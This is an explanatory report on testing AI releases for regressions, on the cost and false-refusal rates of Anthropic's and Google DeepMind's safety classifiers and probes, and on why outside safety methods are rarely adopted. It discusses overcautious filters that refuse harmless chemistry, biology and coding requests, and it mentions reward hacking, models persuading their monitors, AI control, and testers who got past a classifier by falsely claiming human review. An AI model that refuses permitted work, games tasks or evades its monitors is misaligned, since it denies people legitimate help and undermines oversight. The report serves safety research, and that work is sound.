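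These graders would need careful checking, because a faulty grader can make a model appear to have regressed when it hasn't. On the difficult prompts, GPT-5.5's safety score for hateful content was 0.868, down from 0.943 for GPT-5.4. OpenAI traced the low score to requests to translate text containing disallowed content. Its policies permit such translation.

Removing personal information from the conversations can cause similar problems. OpenAI suspects that this step made GPT-5.5 appear to fabricate facts more often than it did. In a quality test, a model might get a low score for writing a letter without an address, even though the software had deleted the address from the request.

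The developer would also need to replay each request with the old model, in the same simulator as the candidate. Comparing GPT-5.4's simulated harassment rate of 36.5 with GPT-5.2's real rate of 56.0 suggests a 35% fall. But the simulator also underestimated GPT-5.2's rate, at 37.6. Comparing the two simulated rates suggests almost no change, which is closer to the real rise of 13%. OpenAI adopted this kind of comparison for GPT-5.6 because it removes some of the simulator's bias.

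Comparing the old and new models on the same requests can also reveal fairly small losses. Suppose a developer replays 5,000 spreadsheet requests. The new model fails 300 that the old model handled and handles 200 that the old model failed, a net loss of two percentage points. The margin of error is about 0.9 points, so the loss is probably real. With 500 requests and the same proportions, the margin would be about 2.8 points, and the developer could not tell whether the loss was real.

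If 5% of conversations involve spreadsheets, a random sample would need 100,000 conversations to include 5,000 that do. Sampling each important kind of work separately would mean replaying fewer conversations. The developer would also have to include the business traffic and file attachments that OpenAI's study left out, since many of the users who depend on spreadsheets are probably business users or people who attach files.

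Grader errors make a loss look smaller even if they affect both models equally. If the grader correctly judges 90% of good replies and 90% of bad replies, a real loss of two points will appear as 1.6 points on average. If the grader is biased toward the candidate's style, the measured loss could disappear.

Replaying single replies would still miss some regressions. For example, the full effect of the Claude Code caching bug would have appeared only in a simulation that reproduced an hour's pause and then continued for several turns.

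OpenAI's published reports do not describe replaying ordinary requests to grade how well the model does the work. Researchers have built capability benchmarks from WildChat, but Sheahan and Carroll point out that these use small sets of difficult prompts instead of a representative sample.

The closest test OpenAI reports checks factual accuracy on conversations that users had flagged, although that sample consists mostly of earlier models' failures. GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its replies contained an error only 3% less often, because it made more claims per reply. A developer would have to decide which figure matters more to users before using either to approve a launch. OpenAI already has the conversations, the simulator and a way to grade facts, so it could run the same comparison on a random sample of requests that the old model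 answered well.

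## What did safety classifiers have to achieve to run on live products?

To run on a live product, a safety classifier (a filter that blocks harmful requests or replies) has to stop attacks without refusing many ordinary requests or adding much cost. Anthropic has published figures on all three for several versions of a design called Constitutional Classifiers. The first version refused almost half of ordinary traffic, and a version from a year later flagged one request in 2,000.

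### The first generation

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) wanted a filter that could resist universal jailbreaks, which are single attack methods that work on nearly every forbidden question in a field. The filter also had to use little compute, refuse few harmless requests and let users see a reply while the model was still writing it.

The "constitution" is a plain-language list of allowed and forbidden kinds of content. For example, explaining school chemistry is allowed, but helping someone acquire restricted chemicals is not. A language model uses the list to write large numbers of example requests and replies, and the researchers train two classifiers on them. One reads the user's request, and the other reads the reply as the model writes it and can stop it partway through.

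The researchers invited 405 people to attack a prototype that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. After more than 3,000 hours of attempts, nobody had found a universal jailbreak. But the prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai.

To reduce false refusals, Sharma and colleagues greatly expanded the list of harmless topics, varied the training examples more and reset the thresholds (the scores above which the classifiers block content). They also built the classifiers from a smaller model to save money. With these changes, a CBRN version refused about 1.74% of traffic. The better-known figure of 0.38% comes from a version that covered only chemical weapons.

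The researchers set limits on false refusals before choosing thresholds for the chemical-weapons version of the filter. The filter could raise refusals by at most 0.5 percentage points in multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of conversations. The limit was a looser 5% for single questions and for OR-Bench, a public test of false refusals. The researchers then picked the thresholds within these limits that stopped the most jailbreaks. The resulting system blocked 95% of a set of automated attacks, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers.

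They also recommend regression evaluations for the classifiers themselves, because a new version can look better overall but be much weaker against one type of attack.

### What the 0.38% figure measures

Claude already refused some requests without the classifiers. Adding them raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, which is 19 more refused conversations, or 3,800 per million.

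Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the announcement accompanying the paper, adds that the increase was not statistically significant, but the sample was small. If the classifiers caused all 19 extra refusals, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2,300 to 5,900 per million.

Sharma and colleagues found that the increase was more noticeable for chemistry-related questions, so the headline figure understates how often students and chemists would have been refused.

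The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The researchers estimated this from Anthropic's prices and 1,000 real exchanges, which averaged about 19,300 tokens of input and 600 of output, so about 97% of the text the classifiers read was input. Most of the extra cost came from having a second model read long conversations and documents that Claude was already reading.

Sharma and colleagues considered both figures acceptable for a live product. A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) said the same figures had limited the system's "deployment viability", and called the 0.38% a refusal rate. Several people worked on both papers, so Anthropic's standard had probably risen as designs that needed less compute became available.

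### How a probe cut the cost

The 2026 paper describes several versions of the design. Cunningham and colleagues first replaced the separate classifiers for requests and replies with a single "exchange classifier" that reads each reply together with the request. It was harder to defeat but used 50% more compute than the old pair.

They then put a smaller classifier in front of it. The small one reads everything and passes suspicious exchanges to the large one, which makes the final decision. The cost of such a system is

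cost per exchange = cost of first stage + share passed on × cost of second stage

In this version, the first stage used about a third as much compute per exchange as the second and passed about 10% of exchanges on to it. If the second stage uses 1 unit per exchange, the two stages together average 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units, and the first stage accounts for 77% of that. Further reductions in compute therefore had to come mainly from the first stage.

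Cunningham and colleagues replaced the first stage with a linear probe. The probe takes the activations Claude computes as it processes text, multiplies each by a learned weight, and adds up the results to score how likely the exchange is to be harmful. Because Claude computes the activations anyway, the probe adds very little computation. On Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, such a probe would need about 377,000 calculations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

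With a first stage that uses almost no compute and passes on 5.5% of traffic, the total falls to about 0.055 units. That is an eighth of the previous total, which matches the saving the researchers report. Some of the overall savings came from a newer classifier model and faster software rather than from splitting the work into stages. Those changes had already cut the exchange classifier's compute to a third.

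A filter that checks a reply as it appears can also cause a false refusal because of one odd token. To prevent this, Cunningham and colleagues trained the probe on scores averaged over 16 tokens, so that only a consistent signal would count. In use, the software keeps a running average of these scores.

The final system works as follows:

1. The probe scores every exchange while Claude writes its reply.
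2. If the score stays below a threshold, the reply continues as normal.
3. If the score crosses the threshold, a larger classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange.
4. The software combines the two scores, giving 55% of the weight to the probe and 45% to the classifier, and blocks the exchange if the result is too high.

Out of a million exchanges, the probe sends about 55,000 to the second stage, which clears more than 99% of them, and the system flags about 500. If the probe refused requests by itself at the same threshold, it would stop 110 times as many. The second stage probably matters most to scientists, because the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

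### The shadow deployment of December 2025

Anthropic ran the final system as a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, and it flagged 0.05% of queries. The system recorded its decisions without acting on them, so a badly set threshold could not have interrupted anyone's work. The classifiers scored live conversations, so the test also avoided the simulator errors that can affect deployment simulation.

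A shadow deployment can't show what users do after a refusal, such as rephrasing the question or giving up. It also doesn't show which flags are mistakes. Anthropic's summary, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, describes 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries, but the paper defines it as the share of all queries that were flagged. Some of the 500 flagged queries per million may have been real attempts to get dangerous information, in which case the false refusal rate was lower.

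The table below gives the paper's results for four systems, with refusals converted to a rate per million. "Serious weaknesses" are attacks that got substantial answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Cost of the classifiers (last generation = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 attempts | Refusals on production traffic | Refusals per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
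| Last generation | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073% | 730 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038% | 380 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 0.009 | 0.036% | 360 |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050% | 500 |

The final system's classifiers cost 3.5% as much to run as the previous generation's. According to Anthropic, they add about 1% to the cost of serving Claude Opus 4.0 traffic.

The final system refused 140 more requests per million than the version before it. This could be a small regression, which the researchers accepted in return for a much lower cost. But the two systems protected different Claude models, and people may use those models for different things, so the classifiers may not have caused the difference.

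The improvement in protection is also uncertain. Attackers found one serious weakness in the final system in about 198,000 attempts. With only one case, the 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from almost zero to 0.028 per 1,000 attempts, and the upper end is higher than the previous generation's rate.

Anthropic reports in its summary that refusals fell by 87% from the original system, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but these two figures measure different things. The 0.38% is an increase over Claude's own refusals, counted by conversation, for a filter that covered only chemical weapons. The 0.05% is the share of individual queries flagged by a filter for all CBRN weapons. The difference in counting could matter a great deal, because if conversations had five queries each, a rate of 0.05% per query would affect about 0.25% of conversations.

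The last-generation system in the table is a closer comparison because it also covered CBRN weapons. The refusal rate fell from 0.073% to 0.050%, a drop of about 32%. Better training data and different thresholds had already cut the last generation's rate from 44% to 0.073%, with the same basic arrangement of one classifier for requests and another for replies. A refusal rate is therefore weak evidence about a design unless the researchers also report how many attacks it stopped at the same setting.

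### Public conversations as a substitute for live traffic

Anthropic also used WildChat to set thresholds for the 2026 systems. Cunningham and colleagues adjusted the last-generation system and the exchange classifier until each refused 0.1% of WildChat, or 1,000 per million. On production traffic, the last-generation system refused 730 per million and the exchange classifier refused 380 per million.

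The public WildChat data overestimated refusals by a factor of 1.4 for one system and 2.6 for the other. In that data, the two systems appeared to refuse equally often, when one actually refused almost twice as often as the other. Applying the same correction to both would not have fixed this. The errors may have differed because the classifiers responded differently to the same kinds of request, or because the two models they protected received different traffic.

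Both errors were harmless to users, who got fewer refusals than expected. But Anthropic might have been able to stop more attacks by making the exchange classifier stricter, without refusing more requests than the older system did. Refusals could also be higher than expected on a product with many chemistry students, whose questions are closer to the forbidden topics than most of WildChat is.

### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

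Google DeepMind used a similar design for a harder problem, detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe the probes they built for this in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. False alarms are hard to avoid because these requests resemble those that people who defend computer systems make in their everyday work, and to some extent ordinary programming requests. Having another language model of similar ability read every request could double the cost of running Gemini.

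The researchers trained most of their probes on short inputs, then tested them on inputs that averaged more than 900,000 tokens. Some probes failed almost completely. A simple linear probe missed 14% of short harmful requests but 99% of long ones.

Other probes failed by raising false alarms. One kind uses only the highest scores in the input, so a longer input gives it more chances to find a high score by accident. If each token has a one-in-a-million chance of a misleadingly high score, an input of 1,000 tokens has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, while an input of 900,000 tokens has a 59% chance. In the tests, one such probe wrongly flagged 1.1% of short ordinary requests and 82% of long ones.

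Training on long inputs largely solved the problem but cost 22 times as much. Kramár and colleagues found designs that worked on long inputs even when trained only on short ones. The probe they selected averages scores within windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average. It missed 3% of long harmful requests and wrongly flagged 1.2% of long ordinary ones.

The researchers weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because real attacks on a live product are very rare. Suppose ten requests in every million are harmful, and a filter catches nine of them but also flags 0.05% of the harmless ones. Of the 509 or so requests it flags, about 500 are harmless.

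Kramár and colleagues counted a false alarm on a harmless cybersecurity request only a twenty-fifth as much as one on ordinary traffic, because they considered occasional mistakes on such requests acceptable. The selected probe wrongly flagged 0.7% of short ordinary requests and 6.7% of short cybersecurity requests, so someone who defends networks for a living would see about ten times as many false alarms as other users.

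The probe decides alone when its score is very low or very high, and Gemini 2.5 Flash decides the rest. Anthropic's system also has a language model check the probe's uncertain cases, though its probe can clear an exchange but can't block one by itself. Combining the probe with Flash gave a lower weighted error than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost, which implies that Flash read only about 2% of the requests. The saving is clear, but the gain in accuracy is uncertain because the margins of error are wide and mostly overlap.

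The findings informed Google's decision to run probes in the versions of Gemini that people use. The published error rates come from test sets, some built from past user traffic, so they don't measure how often the live probes interrupt legitimate work.

### When a developer accepts more false alarms

The 0.05% rate is not a general requirement for release. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with safeguards covering certain requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and copying the model's abilities into another model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic said it had tuned the safeguards conservatively to release the model quickly, and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. They triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average.

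That limit can't be compared directly with 0.05% of queries, because a session may contain many queries. But at 0.05% per query, a session would need about 100 queries to have a 5% chance of triggering the safeguards.

Anthropic knowingly accepted many false alarms in biology. It explained in August that misuse in biology could be catastrophic, and that accepting the false alarms had allowed it to offer Fable 5 to users in other fields. So without an overcautious filter, most people might not have had access to the model at all, though the filter removed much of its benefit for biologists. In July, the company added a stricter cybersecurity classifier and admitted that the classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reports.

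When a request to Fable 5 is flagged, the older and less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead. This is more useful than a refusal, but the answer may be worse than the one Fable 5 would have given. That damage is harder to measure, because a test that counts refusals would miss it.

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same trained model with different safeguards, so comparing their scores gives an estimate of the loss. In Anthropic's own results, Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 percentage points lower on Terminal-Bench, the set of command-line tasks. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the programmer paddo (2026) points out that a footnote attributes the gap to the cybersecurity safeguards, although the tasks had nothing to do with cybersecurity. The comparison works like an ablation of the whole filter, and the loss it shows is much larger than a refusal rate would suggest.

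Users also need to know when a safeguard has acted. At launch, Fable 5 had hidden safeguards for requests about developing frontier language models. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic apologised after criticism and made them visible, but warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. If a filter changes answers without notice, users can't tell its effects from a fault in the model, and their complaints are less useful to the developer in finding the cause.

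### Safety methods that change the model

Classifiers are easier to introduce than changes to a model's training because, as Sharma and colleagues note, developers don't have to change how they fine-tune the model. Classifiers also simplify testing because they leave the model's weights unchanged, so the developer can concentrate on refusals, delays, cost and the quality of any substitute answers. A change in training can affect replies on any subject, as ChatGPT's goblins showed.

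In early experiments, Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned models on successful attacks. They turned to classifiers because the improvement did not reliably carry over to new settings, for example from ordinary text to code. Kramár and colleagues also consider current training methods too weak to prevent misuse without further protection.

Developers use training-time safety methods on their products, usually alongside filters. In its 2025 announcement, Anthropic says it has used Constitutional AI to align Claude. This technique trains a model with feedback from another AI guided by written principles. The announcement reports refusals and added cost for the classifiers but no comparable checks for Constitutional AI.

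A more recent example is Claude Opus 5. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic fine-tuned the model to follow its constitution and deliberately kept cybersecurity tasks out of its training. Anthropic also gave Opus 5 a two-stage filter that starts with a probe and sends cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 less often than Fable 5's safeguards do. Keeping cybersecurity tasks out of training may have made a more permissive filter acceptable, although the article does not make that connection.

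Leaving cybersecurity tasks out of training could also have made Opus 5 worse at related work, such as finding ordinary bugs. Anthropic could measure the effect of Fable 5.1's filter by running the same model with different safeguards. But to measure the effect of the missing tasks as directly, it would have to train a second version of Opus 5 that included them.

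## Why do methods developed outside the companies struggle to pass?

No frontier developer appears to have published a case in which it tried a named outside safety method on a candidate model and rejected the method because it caused a capability regression. The proposed explanations are based on statements by company researchers, the outside work that companies have used, and inference.

The fullest statements come from two Google DeepMind researchers interviewed in 2025 on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. Neel Nanda, who leads a team that studies how models work internally, said that the people who choose safety techniques for a frontier model ask whether a technique solves a problem that matters to them, what else it damages, how much it adds to the cost of running the model, and how hard it is to implement. Rohin Shah, Nanda's manager, said that a single set of weights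 has to satisfy perhaps 100 constraints, such as following instructions, answering quickly and working in many languages. A safety change can unexpectedly harm any of these.

Neither researcher named an outside method that had failed, and both work for the same company. Nanda also said that getting a technique into a production model is much harder than getting a safety team to work on it, so insiders probably face many of the same difficulties.

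### Smaller models and unseen traffic

Academic groups usually test on open models that are smaller and older than the ones companies are about to release. Zephyr-7B, a standard model in unlearning research, came out in 2023. A method that does not damage such a model may still damage a much larger one with far more post-training.

On the other hand, small models may exaggerate the damage, since Dutta and colleagues generally found that fewer answers flipped when they compressed larger models. Testing on several sizes would show whether side effects grow or shrink. But even developers find it hard to predict what will carry over. When Anthropic found problems in Claude 4, it did not at first know which changes to its safety training would work beyond the situations it had tested. Anthropic could try those changes on later versions of Claude, which an outside group can't do.

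Outsiders also can't see production traffic or many of a company's tests, so they may never encounter the failure that would rule out their method. For example, Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared their own probe designs with published ones, including the attention probe, which learns which parts of a text to weight most heavily. The attention probe missed 10% of short harmful requests, about the same as the design they selected (9%). But when the harmful request was part of a very long input, the attention probe missed 88%, compared with 3% for the selected design. Attention probes do very well on public datasets where the training and test texts are alike, so a researcher who used only those datasets would have had little reason to look for something better.

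Outsiders could have built a similar test, because Kramár and colleagues made their long inputs by combining short requests with openly licensed code. But outsiders probably didn't know that length mattered so much, and they may not have had the money to process inputs of 900,000 tokens. A company can share such findings without releasing any user's data, as Google DeepMind did by publishing the paper.

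### One change among many

A method that works well on its own may cause problems when a developer combines it with other changes, as apparently happened with OpenAI's April 2025 GPT-4o update. Suppose a release contains 20 other changes, and an outside method has a 2% chance of interacting badly with each. The chance of at least one bad interaction is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. Outside researchers can't test for these interactions because they don't know what the other changes are.

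Shah said that adding a useful dataset to post-training sometimes makes the model worse at something unrelated, so the developer can't use the dataset. This is the closest thing to a documented rejection, but he gave no example and did not say whether any of the datasets came from outside the companies.

Outside methods would do worse if employees can see which test got worse, adjust the method and try again, while outside researchers may never learn that a company tried their method. Interactions alone can't explain the difference, because the companies' own changes carry the same risk.

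A method that changes every reply is also harder to approve than one that acts rarely. A filter that blocks 0.05% of harmless requests and leaves the rest alone can lower the average success rate on harmless requests by at most 0.05 percentage points. A training method that lowers that average by 0.5 points does at least ten times as much damage, and it could lower the score on any test in the suite. Some scores will also fall by chance, so testers have to work out which drops the method caused.

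But this is a reason to test more, not to assume that broad changes are harmful. The extra training stage that Zhao and colleagues tested raised average capability scores. Filters can also harm performance on particular kinds of task, as Fable 5.1's lower score on command-line tasks suggests.

### Delay, cost and upkeep

A safety method can add overhead to every request a company serves, so overhead that seems minor in a paper can count heavily against it. Shah said a method is probably a nonstarter if it does a lot of extra work after the model has written its reply, while the user waits. He also warned against methods that involve many teams, such as one that reads the model's activations and connects them to the software around the model.

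Nanda gave the example of steering Gemini to be more ethical by strengthening one concept in its activations. This would take very little extra computation, but engineers would have to add it to complex, highly optimised code that many other people use. Those people would then have to check whether the change could break their work, and such changes meet a lot of resistance. A classifier that reads only the model's text output is easier to add.

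Someone inside the company also has to maintain the method. A probe, for example, usually needs retraining for each new model because it depends on that model's activations. The researchers who invented the method may have moved on to another project by then.

These obstacles don't always prevent adoption. Google's probes read Gemini's activations, and Kramár and colleagues thank 15 people for helping add them to the live product. Google presumably thought the work was worthwhile because the probes performed about as well as a language-model classifier at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost.

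Academic results can also make a method look better than it is. Shah said that academia tends to reward complicated methods and poorly tuned baselines (the existing methods used for comparison). Researchers may spend months improving their own method but run the baseline once with its default settings. Kramár and colleagues avoided one form of this problem by training every probe, old and new, from 100 random starting points and keeping the version that did best on a separate set of data. This lowered the weighted error rate by an average of 0.8 percentage points compared with a typical starting point, so doing it only for the new probes would have given them an unfair advantage.

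According to Nanda, the standard way to fix a safety problem is to add fine-tuning data that addresses it, and this often works. That simple fix may be the baseline that matters most to a company, and an outside method has to beat it by enough to justify the extra engineering. Nanda doesn't expect the fix to work for deception, however, so companies may need other methods for that.

### Do the companies' priorities matter more?

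Alternatively, companies may accept regressions when they want the benefit, and outside methods may fail mainly because nobody inside the companies wants them enough.

Google DeepMind's changing attitude to jailbreaks is the clearest support for this. Outside researchers spent years publishing attacks and defences, and some concluded that models were impossible to defend. Shah said that Google DeepMind "hadn't even tried to stop the jailbreaks", because its models were not yet capable enough for misuse to be a serious worry. So the company would probably have ignored a good defence in 2023 or 2024, whatever its test scores. By late 2025 it was trying to stop jailbreaks, and Shah said it would definitely use research on how to defend against them.

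Companies have also knowingly accepted losses. Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort to shorten waits, and released Fable 5 with safeguards it expected to block some harmless requests. OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026 despite protests from users who found its replacement cold. Fortune (2026) reported that 0.1% of ChatGPT users, which it estimated could be about 100,000 people, still chose GPT-4o every day.

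Engagement has sometimes outweighed staff warnings, as when OpenAI launched the April 2025 GPT-4o update. A safety method that made ChatGPT less engaging would have been hard to promote in October 2025, when the company was pushing to increase daily users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries based their account of OpenAI on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, some of whom spoke with the company's approval.

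This is good evidence that commercial goals affect releases, but it concerns ChatGPT's personality rather than safety methods developed outside the company. The retirement of GPT-4o also shows that OpenAI will sometimes disappoint loyal users, although that group was so small that losing some of them would have done the company little harm.

A company can also want a method but not use it. Shah said Google DeepMind cares about safety but can work on only a few improvements at a time, because each takes so much checking. His team had plenty of ideas and needed more people to implement them. He advises outsiders to treat companies as apathetic, even though he considers them well motivated. Nanda said companies often miss useful opportunities because people are busy and nobody has the job of looking for them.

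*On closed-door AI safety research*, a forum essay, speculates that a company could discover an effective safety technique, decide it was too expensive to use, and keep it secret, though no such case is publicly known.

A company's priorities probably determine which methods it tries seriously, and test results then determine which of those it keeps. The public evidence doesn't show how many methods fail at each stage. A company could fill much of this gap by publishing how many safety methods it tried for a release, how many of them came from outside, and why it dropped any of them.

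### The companies' case for caution

At a frontier developer's scale, even a rare fault affects many people, and a small test can miss it. If a fault appears in 0.1% of replies, an academic test with 300 prompts has a 74% chance of missing it.

False refusals are a particular concern because people who can't get help with ordinary work may switch to another product. If that product has weaker safeguards, an overcautious filter could reduce safety overall. Companies have not published how many users leave after wrongful refusals, but Anthropic updated its Fable and Mythos models after complaints that included refusals of legitimate requests. Nanda said that a filter must rarely activate on normal traffic, and that papers often don't check this.

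But scale also makes small safety benefits more valuable. A method that prevented one harmful reply in every 100,000 conversations would prevent 10,000 in a billion. The companies' size is therefore a good reason to measure side effects precisely, but it does not justify leaving a promising method untested.

### Outside work that companies have used

When 80,000 Hours asked which outside research had been most useful to Google DeepMind, Shah named the work on AI control by Redwood Research, a non-profit. AI control aims to prevent harm even if a model is trying to cause it, for example by having a trusted weaker model monitor an untrusted stronger one. Google DeepMind already planned to monitor its models, but Redwood gave it a way to compare monitoring schemes by safety and usefulness. Shah expects arguments of this kind to be part of the company's case that Gemini is safe.

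He also mentioned papers on monitoring a model's written reasoning, including some that test whether a model can persuade its monitor to ignore a problem. Together they gave him useful evidence about when such monitoring fails, though no single paper was decisive.

Google's probes also draw on academic research. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced linear probes in 2016 to study what models represent internally, and other researchers later adapted them to detect harmful requests. The design that Kramár and colleagues selected combines attention probes with a rule that takes the highest average score from a moving window of text. Both ideas came from earlier papers. Google DeepMind tested and changed outside ideas before using them, rather than adopting a finished outside product.

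None of these examples involves changing the weights of the model that people use. Shah considers datasets, metrics, evaluations and monitors fairly easy to adopt, and of these only a dataset changes the weights. This fits the view that fear of regressions keeps companies from adopting some outside methods, but also the view that companies choose whatever takes the least work, since a new evaluation requires little coordination between teams.

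Outside work is also more likely to pass when it solves a current problem for the company. Nanda pointed out that reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating on the task) and false statements make products less useful. Monitoring a model's reasoning to catch cheating can win support from product teams and later help with more serious safety problems. He thinks safety research that never makes a model more useful is probably bad, with exceptions such as evaluations.

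### What a stronger submission would contain

According to Nanda, an outside group should aim to convince a company's safety team that its method deserves more of their time. That team can then test the method on the company's own models and private evaluations, so the outside group doesn't have to reproduce a launch review. Shah said he would find a dataset fairly compelling if it improved a metric that mattered and didn't worsen three others that it seemed likely to worsen.

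A submission that also covered the gaps in most academic papers would include:

- results for the original and changed models on the same tasks, with repeated runs and error bars;
- thousands of ordinary harmless prompts, to measure new refusals;
- long conversations and tasks that use tools;
- preference comparisons in which the judges don't know which model wrote which answer;
- the extra waiting time, computing cost and length of replies;
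- results on several models of different sizes and from different developers;
- a comparison with the simplest existing fix, tuned as carefully as the new method.

Suppose a university group has a training dataset that makes models harder to jailbreak. The group trains three open models on it and compares each with its original version. Assume that running a model costs $1 per million tokens, using a stronger model as a grader costs $5 per million, and a person paid $30 an hour needs ten minutes to compare two answers.

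| Check | Sample | Precision | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks with known answers | 5,000 tasks, three attempts by each version of the three models | Within about 0.8 points for each model | $180 |
| Ordinary prompts | 10,000, answered once by each version of the three models | Five new refusals would mean a rate of 0.05%, and probably no more than 0.12% | $720 |
| Long tasks with tools | 300 tasks, five attempts by each version of the three models | Within about 2.5 points for each model | $4,500 |
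| Blind preference comparisons | 1,100, on the largest model only | Win rate within about 3 points | $5,500 |

The total is $10,900. The costs are based on an assumed 2,000 tokens for each short task or ordinary prompt and 500,000 for each attempt at a long task. If 8% of answers on the short tasks flip between right and wrong, the margin of error is 1.96 × √400 / 5,000, or about 0.8 percentage points. If the two versions' success rates on the same long task typically differ by 22 points, mostly by chance, the margin for the long tasks is 1.96 × 22 / √300, or about 2.5 points.

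This budget leaves out salaries, training the models, testing the defence against attacks and rerunning anything that goes wrong. Those could easily cost more than the capability checks. If running the models cost ten times as much, the long tasks alone would cost $45,000. Good tasks that test tool use are also hard to find. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has only 66, so the group would have to combine several public sets.

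The group could start with the short tasks and ordinary prompts, which together cost only $900. If it found a large regression, it would save the rest of the money. If not, it could show the results to someone at a company before paying for the long tasks and human judges.

These samples are large enough to detect some regressions that an average would hide. If 5% of the short tasks involve spreadsheets, the margin of error for those 250 tasks is about 3.5 points, so a 20-point loss on spreadsheet work would be obvious but a two-point loss could be missed. The group should also decide before testing how large a loss it would accept, so it can't choose a convenient limit afterwards.

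The group could use WildChat for the ordinary prompts, as Sheahan and Carroll did in an experiment of similar size. But WildChat is a poor source of long tasks that use tools, and it can't show how the method would interact with the other changes in a company's next release.

### How outsiders can get access

The easiest form of access is a conversation before the research begins. Shah said that surprisingly few outside researchers ask a company employee whether a planned project would be useful. He and Nanda receive too many emails to answer them all, but newer members of their teams often have more time. Nanda praised Redwood and METR for talking to company researchers throughout their projects. Outsiders can learn about a company's needs from these conversations, although people who already know someone there have an advantage.

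Fellowships let junior researchers work with company staff. For example, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) include researchers from the Anthropic Fellows programme, the ML Alignment and Theory Scholars programme (MATS), Redwood and Anthropic. Their method, inoculation prompting, changes training prompts to ask explicitly for an unwanted behaviour, such as cheating on a coding test. In four settings, models trained this way learned less of the unwanted behaviour without losing much of the ability the training was meant to teach. Because the method changes only training prompts, it adds nothing to the time or cost of answering users.

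Fellowships may bring people into companies more often than they bring in finished methods. Arthur Conmy, a former MATS scholar whom Nanda mentored, later proposed the Gemini probe project and runs Google DeepMind's work on applying interpretability research to its products. This route can get outside ideas adopted, but it doesn't help a research group that wants to remain independent.

Government institutes can get deeper access. Anthropic let testers from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute attack its classifiers before and after deployment. The testers got around an early classifier by falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed the content, and Anthropic fixed the weakness. Outside findings can therefore change a live system, but the testers were looking for ways past the safeguards, so their work does not show that institutes can check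 whether a method has made ordinary answers worse.

Wider access raises legal and security problems. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research (2025)* argues that existing monitoring software makes it increasingly feasible to give researchers structured access to data on how people use deployed models. But it says researchers would probably need safe harbours, which legally protect those who act in good faith. Shah warned that some outside evaluators may be less able than Google to protect sensitive information, such as tests about weapons of mass destruction.

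A company could avoid sharing private conversations by running an outsider's method itself and reporting only the change in each category of test. It would have to limit the number of attempts so that researchers couldn't tune their methods to the hidden tests. Sheahan and Carroll suggest another option, in which people agree to make their conversations public and companies check how well those conversations predict behaviour in private traffic. They also want newer public data that includes long conversations and tool use, which outside researchers would need for the most expensive part of the example above.
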